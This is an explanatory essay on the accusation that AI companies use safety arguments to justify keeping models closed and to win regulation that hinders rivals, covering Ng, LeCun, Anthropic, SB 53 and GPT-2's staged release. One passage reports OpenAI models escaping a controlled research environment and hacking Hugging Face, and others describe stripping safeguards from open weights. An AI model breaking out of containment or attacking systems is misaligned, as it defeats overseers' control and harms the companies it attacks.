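# The charge that safety-justified secrecy serves the leading AI companies

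## What the charge says and the events that prompted it

The charge is that secrecy and regulation defended on safety grounds protect the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies from competition. Most of the companies that build the strongest AI systems keep them on their own servers. Customers can use the systems but cannot copy them, and outsiders learn only what the companies choose to publish about how they are built. The companies defend this partly on safety grounds, arguing that a powerful system could help a malicious person make a weapon and that a still more powerful one might escape human control. In 2023 several well-known machine-learning researchers and advocates of open-source software replied that the secrecy was good business, and that talk of human extinction made it look respectable while pushing governments towards rules that small competitors could not afford to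 follow.

The critics aim the charge mainly at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google, which owns the laboratory Google DeepMind, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. These are the incumbents, the companies that already lead the market. They compete over frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far.

### What a company can withhold

An AI model of this kind consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running it on vast quantities of text or other data and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. As the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explains, the finished weights determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with a copy of them, and computers powerful enough to run them, has the working model.

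Some developers release models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. Other developers have closed models, whose weights they keep private while letting people send requests through a website or a programming interface. Much of the 2023 argument used the looser phrase "open source", but the dispute was usually about the weights. The Associated Press reporter O'Brien (2023) noted in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* that computer scientists disagree about which components have to be public for an AI system to count as open source.

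The NTIA describes several practical consequences of releasing them. Users can adapt the model to their purposes for far less than it costs to train one from scratch, and they can remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model or withdraw it, since anyone who downloads it can make further copies. Users can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital, for example, doesn't have to send patient records to an AI company. People abuse closed models too, by using prompts that elicit forbidden answers or by retraining the models through the company's interface. But the company can watch for this and respond.

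The difficulty arises because these facts matter to both safety and business. Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders remove its safeguards and lets competitors build products without paying the developer. A company would therefore have reason to withhold the weights whether its motives were purely commercial or purely protective.

Besides a model's weights, a company can withhold its methods, including the model's size, training data, hardware and training procedure. A rival that knows the methods still needs the money and computers to build its own model, so publishing them gives away less than publishing the weights, though it may reveal what a competitor most wants to know. The safety argument for withholding methods concerns how quickly others can reach dangerous capabilities, rather than whether they can remove safeguards from an existing system. Developers can make these choices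 separately. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, describes openness as a spectrum on which a developer might publish the code that runs a model but keep its weights, or share the weights with very little documentation.

Companies can also withhold information about risks and incidents, such as what tests they ran, how the model did on them and what went wrong after release. They can disclose all of this while keeping the model closed. For example, they can publish model cards, documents that describe a model's intended uses and its results in safety tests. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats selective disclosure as a means of political influence in its own right. Nine of the 17 experts on American AI policy interviewed for the study raised what it labels information management, where companies share, withhold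 or distort the information policymakers see. Withholding information about risks and incidents is the hardest kind of secrecy to defend on safety grounds, because regulators and users need that information to protect themselves. Some details should stay secret, such as a step-by-step account of how a model helped with a pathogen, but a good argument for keeping weights closed does not justify hiding a failed safety test.

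### The events of 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The accompanying *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency to license powerful models. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* also records Senator Dick Durbin's surprise at hearing companies plead for regulation, when he was used to them asking government to stay away. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is the best-known statement of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction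 or an equally permanent disaster. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. It also pointed out that leaders from Meta, the owner of Facebook, had not signed.

Governments acted in the autumn. President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October, and within days Britain convened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. The order defined a class of large, general-purpose models that could pose serious risks, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control, and it called for a study of what happens when developers release the weights of such models. Yet it also promised to stop dominant firms from using chips, computing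 power and data to disadvantage competitors, so the worry about market power was already inside the document that critics feared would entrench it. (President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.)

The dispute became public around the time of the order and the summit, when Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and investor, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued with Hinton about whether fear of extinction was serving the big companies. Both signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories granted that people can abuse open models, but replied that people can abuse proprietary ones too, that public scrutiny makes technology safer, and that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power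 and hurt competition. In December Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance to promote open development. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft already had their own group, the Frontier Model Forum. O'Brien described the argument by then as being about both safety and who would profit.

### Moats and regulatory capture

Critics of the incumbents borrow much of their vocabulary from business and economics. A moat is a lasting advantage that rivals cannot easily copy, such as a patent, a famous brand, or a training method nobody else knows. A law can also be a moat if compliance costs a large company little and a small one a great deal. The law professor Dickinson (2026) makes this part of the charge in *Law Proofing the Future*, warning that large technology companies help write the rules meant for them and so "convert public fears into private moats".

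That warning draws on the wider idea of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971, when he argued that regulation is as a rule "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. Dickinson explains that this happens because a company with billions at stake will hire experts and lobbyists to shape a rule, while each member of the public stands to lose too little to do the same. In a fast-moving technical field, officials also depend on the industry to understand what they are regulating.

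Wei and colleagues offer a stricter test. They count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. A rule that happens to benefit a company is not capture, and neither is a good rule that a company lobbied for. If a licensing law reduced the chance of a catastrophe by enough to outweigh its harms, it would not be capture, even if OpenAI had asked for it and small firms had suffered under it. So one cannot fully settle whether safety rules are a form of capture without judging how large the danger is.

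Capture can also produce too little regulation. Most people who bring up capture in AI debates mean the kind Stigler described, in which incumbents support strict rules, such as licences, to shut out newcomers. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about weak rules or none. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, and the claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. These counts reflect what journalists chose to cover and do not measure how much capture there is. A company that lobbies to defeat a safety law may be guilty of capture in this broad sense, even though its lobbying is evidence against the charge considered here, that incumbents want such laws because of what they do to rivals.

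### Four claims in one

People tend to accept or reject the charge whole. It contains at least four claims, though, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

- Keeping models and methods secret gives the leading companies a commercial advantage.
- Safety is not the real reason for the secrecy, or at any rate not the main one.
- Warnings of catastrophe produce rules that burden rivals more than incumbents.
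- The companies intend those rules to burden their rivals.

The claims about commercial advantage and burdensome rules concern effects. In principle, an investigator could test them by looking at markets and statutes, without knowing what any executive believed. The claims that safety is a pretext and that the companies mean to hinder their competitors concern motives. The useful evidence for those is what people wrote in private, what they asked legislators for, and how they behaved when safety and profit conflicted.

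Showing that secrecy benefits a company doesn't establish that the company keeps secrets for that reason, or vice versa. Locksmiths profit from warnings about burglary, but burglary is still a real danger. An executive might sincerely fear what an open model could do and still benefit from the lack of competition that comes with keeping it closed. A company might also hide its methods purely to stay ahead and gain very little, because others work the methods out or find better ones. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 report on how to release powerful models, describes open-weight models catching up with closed ones within a few months. If that is right, the advantage from secrecy may be real but short.

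The same separation holds for regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a centralised government regulator for AI, but grants that the process of capture "need not be a corrupt one". Officials can come to see the world as the industry does without anyone planning it. The paper also observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than seeking new ones to keep out competitors, which is awkward for the critics. This observation concerns the wider technology industry and may or may not apply to AI companies.

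The companies never said that safety was their only reason for secrecy. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in April 2023 that there were "near-term and commercial incentives against open source", and gave the danger of far more capable future systems as a longer-term concern. Fortune (2023) reported that the large technology companies that had closed off their models all cited competition as well as safety. Evidence of a commercial motive therefore doesn't contradict the companies' account. The disagreement is over how much safety influenced their decisions, and whether a company would have made the same decision without that concern.

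None of the four claims implies that the danger is imaginary, because a warning can be both self-serving and correct. Many who make the charge do think the fear of extinction is far-fetched, which makes them quicker to look for another explanation of why companies voice it.

Four questions help in assessing the charge. The first is why the companies withheld their models and methods, which bears on whether safety was a pretext. The second is what they asked lawmakers for once there were bills with real costs, which is probably the best available guide to what they intended. The third is whether secrecy or regulation in fact kept rivals out, which determines whether the claims about effects are correct. The fourth is who funds and employs the people on each side. A person's funding or employer doesn't make their argument wrong, but it affects how far to trust their account of their own motives,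 and this problem isn't limited to the incumbents. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, since companies have made them against competitors when it suited their own interests.

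## The critics' case: fear of extinction protects the companies that spread it

### Two different accusations

Andrew Ng made the charge bluntly in an interview with the *Australian Financial Review* at the end of October 2023. Ng co-founded Google Brain, a deep-learning research group at Google, and taught Sam Altman at Stanford. According to Business Insider, he said that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. He had in mind laws that would require a licence to build AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes him calling this a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that combines two bad ones, the belief that AI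 could cause human extinction and the wish to impose burdensome licences.

That is an accusation of bad faith, and Ng didn't always press it so hard. In his newsletter of the same week, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (2023), he accepted that many people who worry about extinction are sincere. He then listed those who could profit from fear: individuals who earn speaking fees, non-profits that raise funds, and legislators who attract donations by acting tough. He mentioned large companies only after these, saying that their lobbyists were asking for licences. When he addressed a Senate forum on 6 December, he put large companies first. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he told senators that they were hyping fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" and lock in their market.

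In all of these statements Ng reasoned from incentives. He cited no memo or conversation in which anyone at a company admitted to exaggerating. A year later, in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024), he acknowledged that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess" and wrote that he would rather argue about what a policy does.

Yann LeCun named names. In a post on X in late October 2023 he wrote that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying". Tangermann, in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, also quotes him accusing the three of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". LeCun was addressing Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, another academic who had warned of catastrophe. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he told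 them that their fear-mongering was giving ammunition to corporate lobbyists. He didn't think they meant to. In a later post, which Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes, he told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research. (Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat.)

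LeCun was also more generous than Ng about the executives. VentureBeat reported that he thought some of the leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong. He thought their fault was an "unwarranted superiority complex", which led them to believe that they could be trusted to build AI but the general public could not. He did remark that at least one big technology company, meaning his employer Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk", which sounds like a claim that the others were, but he then said that lying was "a big word that I haven't used".

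LeCun's accusation is less damning than Ng's but much harder to disprove. If private emails showed that Altman was deeply worried about extinction, they would refute Ng's claim that the fear is a pretext but not LeCun's accusation, because LeCun already grants that the executives are afraid and objects to how they use that fear.

### Why the critics think closing AI is dangerous

The critics also made an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They said the risk of extinction is speculative, while licensing predictably favours companies with lawyers and capital. They argued that open models let outsiders find flaws that the makers miss, so closing AI gives up a source of safety. It also concentrates power in a few companies, which they considered a bigger danger than the one the rules are meant to prevent.

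Ng made the most specific case that the risk is speculative. He had sought out people who feared extinction, and he found that their arguments came down to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove. For the Senate he tried a rough calculation of the chance that AI takes over and kills everyone in the next hundred years. He put the chance that a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at under 0.1%, the chance that other leading systems then fail to raise the alarm or stop it at under 1%, and the chance that it gains the means to kill everyone at under 1%. Multiplying gives

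0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million. At that rate one would expect to wait about a billion years for the catastrophe.

Ng said that he meant this as an illustration and that his assumptions were debatable. The multiplication works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. If a system goes rogue because of a flaw in training methods that all the leading companies use, the other systems might well share the flaw, and the chance that they fail to stop it could be nearer 50% than 1%. Using 50% raises the answer to one in 200,000. Ng also justified his first figure by saying that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario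 Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks afterwards. Hacking a company is far less serious than extinction, but it suggests that knowing what people want isn't enough to make a system do it.

Other critics relied less on this premise. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that AI might one day escape control. They argued that people who use AI to gather power and wealth are a likelier and earlier threat, and that the industry leaders who signed the statement were best placed to do so. They wrote that if those leaders really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the leaders should shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge, though a company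 might keep going because it expects that less careful rivals would continue if it stopped.

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI or Google, recommended safety standards for the most capable models and raised the possibility of enforcing them through licences. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, began *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) as a critical review of the paper. He pointed out that under licensing, a newcomer would need permission to build a model as good as those the incumbents already had. He expected the incumbents' lead to grow, because a company with full access to a leading model can use it to produce training data and improve its successor.

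The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubted that licensing could work. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that training Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, on 384 chips for 60 days cost under a million dollars. They argued that as costs fell, a regulator would have to watch more and more data centres and would gain a few years at most. Yet they warned that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models.

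A rule that nobody can enforce shouldn't shut anyone out, but these two claims can both be true if the rule can be enforced against some people and not others. A start-up that needs customers, investors and a bank account has to obey a licensing law, whereas a criminal group or a foreign government may ignore it. Licensing would then remove the incumbents' lawful competitors and leave the dangerous users in place. And a delay of a few years may do little to prevent catastrophe, but it helps a company trying to establish itself a great deal.

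None of these critics opposed all regulation. Ng wanted government to regulate uses of AI, such as medical devices or lending, and compared limits on a model's size to limits on a motor's horsepower. He also wanted stricter rules for products with wider reach, so that a company with 100 million users would have more obligations than one with a hundred. His horsepower comparison is weaker than it looks, because regulators use the computing power that goes into a model as a rough guide to its abilities, and a large model can do things that a small one can't. A threshold on computing power also spares small developers, much as Ng's reach-based rule would. His complaint has most force for large companies that give their models away, as Meta did, because the threshold doesn't spare them.

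The claim that openness improves safety comes from computer security. Ng told the Senate that some of the most secure software is open source, because anyone can look for weaknesses and developers fix them quickly. Mozilla's joint statement called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control is the only protection from large-scale harm. The signatories also wanted open models to make it easier for new companies to compete. Kapoor and Narayanan warned of a monoculture, because thousands of applications already ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and anyone who found a weakness in that model could exploit all of them.

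The comparison with open-source software works well for accidents and vulnerabilities, which users want fixed, but less well for deliberate misuse. A bank running an open model will install a safer version as soon as one appears, but someone who downloaded the model to write malicious software will keep the old one.

Howard made the fullest case that concentration is the greater danger. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore limit the public to a narrow service such as ChatGPT, while people inside the company keep full access to the model. If AI becomes as powerful as the warnings suggest, everyone who wants money or power will try to get the same access, by stealing the weights or by spending the $100 million or so that he thought a leading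 model cost. Even the smallest company in the Fortune Global 2000 could afford that, as could most governments. Society would then divide into "haves", including criminals who had obtained a copy, and "have-nots" with no comparable means of defending themselves.

Howard's argument is stronger than Ng's because someone who takes the companies' warnings of extinction entirely seriously can still agree with it. He thought that if AI turns out to be only moderately important, licensing would be an unnecessary rule that lets some companies capture a valuable market, which people could live with. But if AI turns out to be the most powerful technology in history, reserving it for a few companies would be a disaster.

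But such a person would have to accept Howard's view of defence. He pointed out that most people are not malicious, and he expected them to use powerful models to protect one another. Having many defenders helps when they can repair what one attacker breaks, but much less when a single attack does irreversible harm, as the release of a dangerous pathogen might. To prevent such an attack, Howard proposed securing the laboratories and DNA printers, which he admitted would be a big job, though a smaller one than policing the world's computers.

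### The charge of distraction

People often combine this argument with another, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, said in 2023 that big technology companies were using a "quasi-religious ideology" to promote their products and strengthen their position. A recent version comes from AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making in Europe. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with the cigarette companies, whose leaders met in New York in 1953 and agreed to ask for more research whenever science threatened their product. He argues that AI executives instead talk up a hypothetical future danger so that discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms seem small and only the makers of AI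 seem able to control it.

The distraction charge and Ng's argument predict different results. Ng feared that talk of extinction would produce heavy regulation that only incumbents could bear. Kayser-Bril thinks it produced light regulation. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the extinction warning and, moments later, praised the American companies' voluntary rules. Within months she was pushing to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Both effects could occur in different places, but a critic who blames the same talk of extinction for both too much regulation and too little would need to explain how it led to each.

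The sequence of events is also weak evidence that one caused the other. Ng, who was following the same negotiations, gave a more direct account in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023). France and Germany had objected to provisions that would burden companies building general-purpose models, and he thought they were right. Their objection had nothing to do with a fear of extinction. Ng did share part of the worry about distraction. He told senators that Congress and the White House have limited time for AI and might spend it on imaginary catastrophes while risky products went unexamined.

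### From licensing to Anthropic

Over the next three years the critics criticized Anthropic more and more, and they extended the charge from licences to much milder rules. Mozilla's 2023 statement had accused no company, but in March 2024 Mozilla wrote that "a clear agenda to stifle competition" lay behind the closed companies' warnings about misuse.

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech titled *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He wrote that signs of self-awareness in AI systems point to something complex inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict, and he called this "inherently very scary". The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025),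 in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes Sacks blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

The law behind the quarrel was probably California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it publicly before it passed. Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard but supported the state law because Congress was slow. He also compared the disclosures to labels on food and medicine. A week later Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue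 below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 itself burdens start-ups. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic benefits from start-ups that pay to build products on its models, and the charge was always about those that train competing models or give them away. Sacks could also say that one mild law encourages other states to pass harsher ones. Still, SB 53 is much milder than the licensing board that alarmed Howard in 2023. Howard had recommended disclosure as an alternative to licensing, and Ng had asked the Senate to require more transparency from companies with large audiences.

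LeCun's language hardened that autumn, and he no longer sounded as if he were describing honest people with an inflated opinion of themselves. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its models to carry out a hacking campaign with little human involvement. When Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, LeCun told him that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* quotes him as saying that they were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". The Stack quoted another critic, who complained that Anthropic had used the report to show off how useful its AI was to intruders. But the incident is a weak argument against open models, because the hackers used a closed one.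 If it supports closed models at all, it does so because Anthropic could see the misuse on its own servers and intervene.

Ng was reluctant to guess at motives in 2024, but by August 2026 he was doing so again. At a conference in Las Vegas, he said that prominent AI laboratories were often behind the fear-mongering and that their aim was to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, reports that Ng acknowledged the risks AI poses to cybersecurity and objected mainly to the story of AI as a new species that could take over the world. The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, on stage with him, thought the choice between open and closed was too crude. She said that physicists publish freely about nuclear reactions while governments tightly control uranium.

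By then, according to press reporting quoted by Techdirt, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta also feared that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt restrictions that might secure the two companies' lead. In 2023 LeCun had accused the head of Google's own laboratory, among others, of attempting regulatory capture.

Sacks, who had left his White House post, repeated his accusation the same August. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that he wanted to leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. Sacks answered that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas he and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize". Sacks's position is close to the one Howard took in 2023, and both men assumed that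 AI has the power Ng had called overhyped. Amodei agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because the strongest models take so much computing power to train and run. He said that open models are only a partial remedy, since people who download them still need the computers to run them.

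## The companies' case for withholding models

### The emails of January 2016

The belief that AI might become too powerful to distribute predates the products it now protects. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind already belonged to Google, emailed Elon Musk. Musk had helped to found OpenAI, a three-week-old non-profit that hoped to spread AI as widely as possible, and Hassabis had noticed its founders praising open source in interviews. He told Musk that open source was not "some sort of panacea" for the safety problem and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the whole exchange from the court record of Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman.

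Hassabis linked to "Should AI Be Open?", a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. Ilya Sutskever summarised its argument for Musk and the other founders. The argument rests on two assumptions: that there will be a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability too fast for anyone to respond, and that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. If both are true and OpenAI publishes everything it learns, someone unscrupulous with an enormous amount of hardware can skip the safety work and finish first, leaving more careful developers no chance to catch up.

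Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI came closer to building AI, it would make sense to "start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

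In early 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that its closeness to Microsoft had undermined its mission to create open-source technology (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024). OpenAI (2024) responded by quoting an email from Sutskever to show that Musk had agreed to less openness. The quotation in the body of the company's post stops just before the email's remark about recruitment.

These emails are good evidence against Ng's claim that the fear is a pretext, at least for OpenAI's origins, because in 2016 the founders were writing in private and had no product to protect. They had also discussed limits on openness before OpenAI launched. In November 2015 Altman planned to write into the bylaws that the board must approve the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published later in the dispute. The company may have acquired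 other motives since, but it did not invent the safety argument to defend ChatGPT.

But the founders also based their decision about how open to be partly on what would help them compete. OpenAI and DeepMind were competing for the same few researchers. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message from 11 December 2015 in which Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". So when Hassabis wrote three weeks later, he was urging a rival to give up openness that helped it hire. He may well have believed his warning, and he was still telling reporters that open source was no panacea in Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023), but the warning also served his company's interest.

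### Why releasing weights is different from selling access

Sutskever's argument was about publishing science, and it is much weaker if progress turns out to be gradual. The more familiar argument, for withholding model weights, assumes only that some people would misuse a powerful model if they had it.

The companies' case begins with the fact that a developer cannot take a release back. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, told the American government that releasing a model's weights is "an irreversible action", after which anyone can use them, however malicious or careless (MIRI, 2024). If someone discovers a year later that the model can help with a weapon, the developer can publish a warning or a safer version, but the original stays in circulation.

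Users can remove the safeguards because a model's training to refuse is stored in the same numbers, called weights, as everything else it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model on examples in which it complies, and can run it without the developer's filters.

A company that hosts the model can instead close an abuser's account, change the system for everyone when someone gets around a safeguard, or withdraw the model. It may notice a problem too late to prevent harm, but it can still correct the mistake.

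These facts favour waiting when a developer is unsure how dangerous a model is, because a company can publish withheld weights later but can't recall them once they are published. How long to wait depends on what would be lost by waiting and how much the company expects to learn in the meantime. Irreversibility alone can't determine this, because publishing anything is irreversible, including a chemistry textbook. In 2024 the NTIA recommended that the government monitor open weights and not prohibit their release, partly because a ban would have cut off the evidence needed to judge the risk. OpenAI (2024) didn't ask for all models to be closed either, and wrote in a comment to the same agency that there were "many paths to safe and beneficial AI".

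Hosting works only while the company keeps the weights private. In 2022, Stability AI let people use a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

A company's restraint also achieves little if another company releases an equally capable model. MIRI expected the weights of powerful systems to become widely available, especially without regulation, because developers had released them so often before. A company that sincerely accepts the argument for withholding its own weights therefore has a reason to want limits on its rivals' releases too. Ng and LeCun feared those limits, which a company could seek for safety or for profit.

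### The trial run with GPT-2

OpenAI first put the argument for withholding models into practice on 14 February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2. The company had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening, GPT-2 could continue coherently for a page or more. On familiar subjects, though, it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

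OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, along with its dataset and training code. It published a technical paper and a version that MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size. The company admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss what such systems might do. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. The next day fast.ai, the group Howard co-founded, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which made a case for releasing the model but did not say that OpenAI should have done so.

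In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release for GPT-2, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. It released a version with 345 million weights that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

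The November findings were mixed. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the August version, and this made OpenAI more willing to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that extremists could do the same. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, which it considered too low to rely on alone. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", but it reported this on the day it published the full model, so the finding could only concern the smaller versions. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

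The fears about GPT-2 itself now look exaggerated. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) notes that by 2024 anyone could train a model of its class for about $20, and much larger ones were freely available. It also quotes Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, comparing the problem to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI has since described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution". The company explained that many of its staff had expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden leap, so they could prepare only by practising on weaker systems. Miles Brundage, who also co-wrote the announcement, accused the company of rewriting its history.

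If OpenAI's later account is right, a belief in a sudden leap lay behind both Sutskever's email and the handling of GPT-2, and the company has since moved away from that belief. That weakens the 2016 argument for keeping the science secret, but not the argument about misuse. GPT-2 is also evidence in OpenAI's favour on the question of motive. The company announced a profit-making arm in March 2019, partway through the model's release, but still gave away the full weights that November. A company using safety as an excuse to keep a valuable product to itself would have found a reason to delay.

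### Methods and risk information

GPT-2 also showed how a case for withholding weights can lead to a case for withholding methods. OpenAI had published a paper on the model, and within six months several groups had built their own. If the weights had been dangerous, keeping them private would have delayed other groups only briefly unless OpenAI had withheld its methods too. DeepMind faced a related choice with Chinchilla, its research on how to get a more capable model from the same computing power. Hassabis later said that the company's ethics board discussed whether publication would help less scrupulous firms. DeepMind published anyway, partly because other people already knew.

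The safety case for hiding methods is weaker than the case for withholding weights. Someone who learned the methods would still need the computers to build a frontier model, so secrecy about methods does little to stop a lone criminal and mainly hinders governments and other AI companies. Sutskever worried about a bad actor with an "overwhelming amount of hardware". In July 2017 he estimated that Google's Brain team had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600.

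The organization most likely to do harm with OpenAI's published research was therefore also its main competitor, DeepMind. OpenAI's founders hardly separated the danger from the competition. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. An outsider who sees only that a company has hidden its methods cannot tell whether it fears that a rival will act recklessly or that the rival will succeed. The GPT-4 report gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details, which leaves the same doubt.

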